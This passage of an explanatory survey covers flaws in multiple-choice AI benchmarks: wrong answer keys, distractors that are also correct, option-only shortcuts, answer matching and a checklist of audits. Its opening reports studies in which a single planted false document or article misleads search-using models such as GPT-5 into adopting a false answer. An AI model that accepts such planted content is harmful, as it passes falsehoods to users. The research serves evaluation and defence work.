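When GPT-5.4 was given every record, it usually rejected the false answer. When it had to search, it made an average of 4.5 searches with the false document present and 7.1 without it, so it often seems to have stopped once it found something that looked like an answer. Stopping early cannot fully explain its errors, because in at least two traced runs it gave the false answer after its searches had returned records that refuted it. The test is also about as hard as it could be in one respect, because only the false document answers the question directly. The result for the true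 report suggests that having the only direct answer matters a great deal.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar effect with longer research tasks. A single misleading document raised the average rate at which models adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

The true answer is easier to find in *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026). Shah and Ozgur generated 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and events, and put one false article at the top of the first search results. For example, several articles give the maximum fine under one invented law as $2.5 million, but the false article gives $8.7 million and describes the true figure as a common mistake. With the false article added, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although its average number of searches and articles read hardly changed. In some runs on the question about the fine, it read five or six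 articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Being misled by the article is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the model than choosing a highlighted answer in SQuAD 2.0, where people made errors much like the systems'. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people resist the false article, because they answered each question under both conditions, and those who saw the false article second had already looked for the answer without it.

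## When the wrong options are flawed

All of these tests depend on the key being right and the distractors being wrong, neither of which is certain in published multiple-choice tests. If a distractor is correct, a model can lose a point for choosing it. A distractor can also contain clues that it is wrong, so that a model can rule it out without using knowledge of the subject or even reading the question.

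### From four options to ten

By mid-2024, the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 questions that more than half of eight small models could answer, and added others from a science website and two sets of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 10%.

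A language model that writes many wrong answers will sometimes write a right one. For MMLU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the distractors for correct answers, and human experts reviewed what it found and removed any distractor that was not wrong. They recorded 1,953 such cases among the questions from MMLU alone. After the review, 83% of the 12,032 questions still had ten options. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, where its lead over GPT-4-Turbo was 9 points instead of 1.

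The review missed some flawed distractors. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had language models check MMLU and MMLU-Pro against 19 rules for writing questions. The models found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and distractors that were also correct in 10% and 22%. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. Models split between the two, which lowers their scores without making the question harder.

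The larger number of distractors could explain the whole increase in flawed questions, so these figures don't show that GPT-4-Turbo writes worse distractors than examiners do. A ten-option question has nine distractors instead of three, and one bad distractor is enough to make the question flawed. If a question with three distractors has a 10% chance of containing one that is actually correct, a question with nine equally reliable distractors has a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The same calculation for implausible distractors gives 20%. Both results are slightly higher than the rates the audit found.

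The audit's figure is also only an estimate. Its best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of verdicts about the writing rules, but a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed on 74%. Kim and Jung found faults in only about 10% of MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. But if 22% of MMLU-Pro questions do have two right options, a model that knew every answer and chose at random between the two would score only 89%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro questions in the pooling study, so many of its errors there may be due to flawed questions.

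### Wrong keys

When the answer key is wrong, the right answer is usually among the distractors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors in MMLU that range from copying mistakes, such as recording C when the source gives B, to questions that lack necessary context. It also introduces MMLU-Redux, a version that experts reviewed.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for more wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63.

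One question asks how importing an entertainment system from China affects American net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The twelve models still don't unanimously contradict most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, and the models had unanimously contradicted the original key in only 34 of those cases (40%). If they caught the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 they found would imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number could be higher, since experts and models both notice obvious mistakes more easily.

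Models can also agree on a wrong answer, especially in harder subjects. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13.4% to 22.3% of the time on three tests, and 79.0% of the time on a much harder one. Some of these answers may have been correct but marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tried to separate faulty answer keys from mistakes that models share. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answer, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it criticised. On 94 questions, none of twelve models chose the answer in the key and at least eight agreed on a different one. The audit found the key or the question faulty in 59 of these, which leaves 35 in which the models probably shared a mistake. Claude is a language model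 too, so it may have made some of the same mistakes and wrongly blamed the key.

Of the 125 questions still judged faulty after the second review, only 22 had plainly wrong answer keys. Another 37 had an equally good alternative answer, 63 were ambiguous, and three had outdated keys. The audit found no faults in 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie.

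Faulty questions may matter more when the leading models have similar scores. In the BenchMarker audit of twelve tests, removing every question that broke two or more writing rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. However, removing the same number of questions at random also put Gemini ahead of Claude, and Gemini's final lead over GPT-5 was only 0.3 points.

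### When people prefer another option

In tests of common sense, the right answer can be a matter of opinion. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* examines 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody saw more than one option from the same question. For 22.4% of the sampled questions from each test, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct.

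One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer marked correct. All three answers are reasonable, and nothing in the question favors one over the others. The researchers inspected the questions on which the ratings and the answer key disagreed, and the two most common problems were this kind of ambiguity and options that did not fit the question's wording.

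An average of five ratings is noisy, so some of the disagreements are probably due to chance. When other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key on more than 87% of the questions. Even on the problematic questions, people chose the key about 70% of the time, and many of these keys are therefore defensible.

The researchers also gave the questions to nine models, all now old.

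| Test | Models, other questions | Models, problematic questions | People, other questions | People, problematic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 84.1% | 53.8% | 94.4% | 71.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.8% | 63.4% | 92.6% | 70.4% |

The paper's claim that models lost more accuracy than people did is true of Social IQa but not of CommonsenseQA, where people lost 22 points and the models 19. A model's errors on such questions are therefore poor evidence that it lacks common sense.

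### Harder distractors are more often correct

As a distractor gets closer to the right answer, it becomes more tempting but also more likely to be correct itself. Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, using cloze questions, in which English learners choose the missing word in a passage. They called a distractor invalid if it fitted the gap at least as well as the intended answer.

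Researchers compared GPT-4o with a small model, Gemma 2 9B, that they had trained to write easy or hard distractors on request. To get varied training examples, they took a model that fills gaps in a passage correctly and hid the words it relied on most. The model then produced words that suited the gap but conflicted with the rest of the passage. They used GPT-4o mini to discard candidates that could pass as right answers, and six other models to sort the remaining ones by difficulty.

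For each gap, GPT-4o ranked three distractors (one original, one easy and one hard) by how well they fitted, and judged whether each was valid.

| Writer | Hard distractor ranked hardest | Invalid easy distractors | Invalid hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.8% | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, with examples from five questions | 53.8% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 73.3% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

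Every writer produced more invalid distractors when asked for hard ones. But the trained model's hard distractors were harder than GPT-4o's and less often invalid, so a better method can improve difficulty and validity together. The ranking also overstates the difficulty of GPT-4o's distractors, because a distractor that fits as well as the correct answer counts as very hard.

Five adult learners checked 25 of the trained model's questions and called the hard distractors invalid in only two of 125 judgments (1.6%). But learners may not notice when a second word would also be correct.

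### Answering without the question

To find distractors that a model can rule out without the question, a tester can hide the question and ask the model to choose from the options alone. The model's accuracy on this test is its *choices-only accuracy*. It should be no better than chance if the options don't reveal which one is correct.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). They compared each score with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The models beat this baseline in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

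Memorised answers did not seem to be the explanation. The researchers showed models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, so that a model could find the right letter only by remembering it. The models did little or no better than the baseline.

The researchers then showed each option by itself, still without the question, and asked whether it was correct. To compare these verdicts with a choice among four options, they gave the model the score it would expect if it guessed among the options it had accepted:

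- 1/n if it accepted n options, including the key
- 0 if it accepted some options but rejected the key
- 1/4 if it accepted none

A model that accepted the correct answer and one wrong option would score 1/2. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options, perhaps because a machine-written ending is recognisable by itself.

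Training reveals more of these clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, estimates how many questions the model answered using clues in the options, assuming it guessed blindly on the rest.

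| Test | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone | Questions given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's extra distractors should have made the correct answer harder to find. Perhaps the model learned to recognise the six distractors that GPT-4-Turbo had added. If it could reject all six, it would be choosing among the original four options, and its score would be close to the 39% it reached on MMLU. The two tests contain different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

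A trained classifier shows which clues exist in the options, but an ordinary model may not use them. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

### Guessing the question from the options

A high choices-only accuracy does not always mean the distractors are bad. Given only the options Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, a model might guess that the question asks for the American capital and answer correctly because it knows the capital. In the 2024 study, the researchers had LLaMA-2 write a question to fit the options of an ARC item and then answer its own question. In 43 cases, it chose the correct answer and had written a question that one of the options answered. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases.

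In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) returned to this with twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested each model on three sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and question set when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions.

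The researchers also read 180 samples of three models' reasoning about ARC options. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns, guessed the question, or relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it chose the right answer and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

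This is good evidence that models sometimes infer the question, but their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose their answers. They may also have seen the questions in training, although none of their guesses matched an original question word for word.

BenchMarker uses the same idea to separate harmful clues from harmless ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and their guess does not match the real question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the estimated share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

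The 6% is probably too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so the models may have memorized some. More importantly, the options may contain shallow clues even when a model guesses the question correctly. TurnTrout's decision tree cannot work out what a question was, yet it also did well on TruthfulQA without the questions. The 6% is better read as the share of questions on which strong models seem to have needed a shortcut. We can infer little from it about how many questions a weaker model could answer with one.

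Some clues are easy to remove once a tester has seen how a model uses them. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, it chose the car engine, the right answer, because it was the only object that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

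### Grading free-form answers

Chandak and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by hiding the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model compares the answer with the key, a method they call answer matching. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, now an old model, on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers exactly. The table uses Scott's π to show how well each method identified the problems that Qwen could solve without seeing the options. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

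| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Showing each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the most probable text | 0.07 |

The 0.26 for multiple choice is low because choosing the right option was a poor sign that the model could produce the answer, not because the model's choices were graded wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not solve the problem unaided.

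A tester who compared only average accuracy would have missed that showing the options separately had much lower agreement than answer matching. The two methods gave almost the same overall accuracy (about 50% and 52%), but the model succeeded on different questions.

On subjects where no program can check the answers, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Removing the options also changed model rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell by more than 20 points without options, and the best of the 2025 models scored 60%. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer answers when they had options to consider.

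Answer matching would accept "does not change" when the key is "zero". It also avoids the trivial mismatches that Truong describes in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, such as a grader rejecting "4.00" because the key is "4". But it does not correct wrong keys, and it works only for questions that have one answer and make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for this reason, and most of the remaining ones were in science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

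Without options, a tester also cannot learn whether a plausible wrong option would change a model's answer. To test that, the tester has to keep the distractors and check them for flaws.

### Checks for each fault

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| A distractor means the same as the key | Have a model compare every distractor with the key, and have a person confirm the matches |
| A distractor is a different right answer | Have experts judge each option separately, without seeing the key |
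| The key is wrong | Send an expert every question on which several strong models agree on another answer, plus a random sample of the rest |
| The key is a matter of opinion | Have people rate the plausibility of each option separately |
| A distractor is too weak | Count how often models choose it when they answer wrongly, and replace it if they never do |
| The options contain surface clues | Train a small model on the options alone and test it on new questions |
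| The options reveal the question | Have a strong model answer from the options and guess the question, then compare its guess with the original |
| Choosing the answer is easier than producing it | Ask the same questions without options and match the answers to the key |

The random sample matters because unanimous models missed 51 of the 85 wrong answer keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected. Showing models evidence can help an expert decide which disputes to examine first. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the unanimous wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without evidence overturned none of 746 answers.

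A tester should repeat all the checks after any repair, because fixing one fault can introduce another. Cleaning HellaSwag to make GoldenSwag cut the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, by BenchMarker's count, but raised the share with mismatched grammar from 68% to 79%. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier also picked the correct answer more often in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag.

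Having a model rewrite the questions is no safer. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, giving them a list of each question's faults. The share of questions with two or more writing faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.
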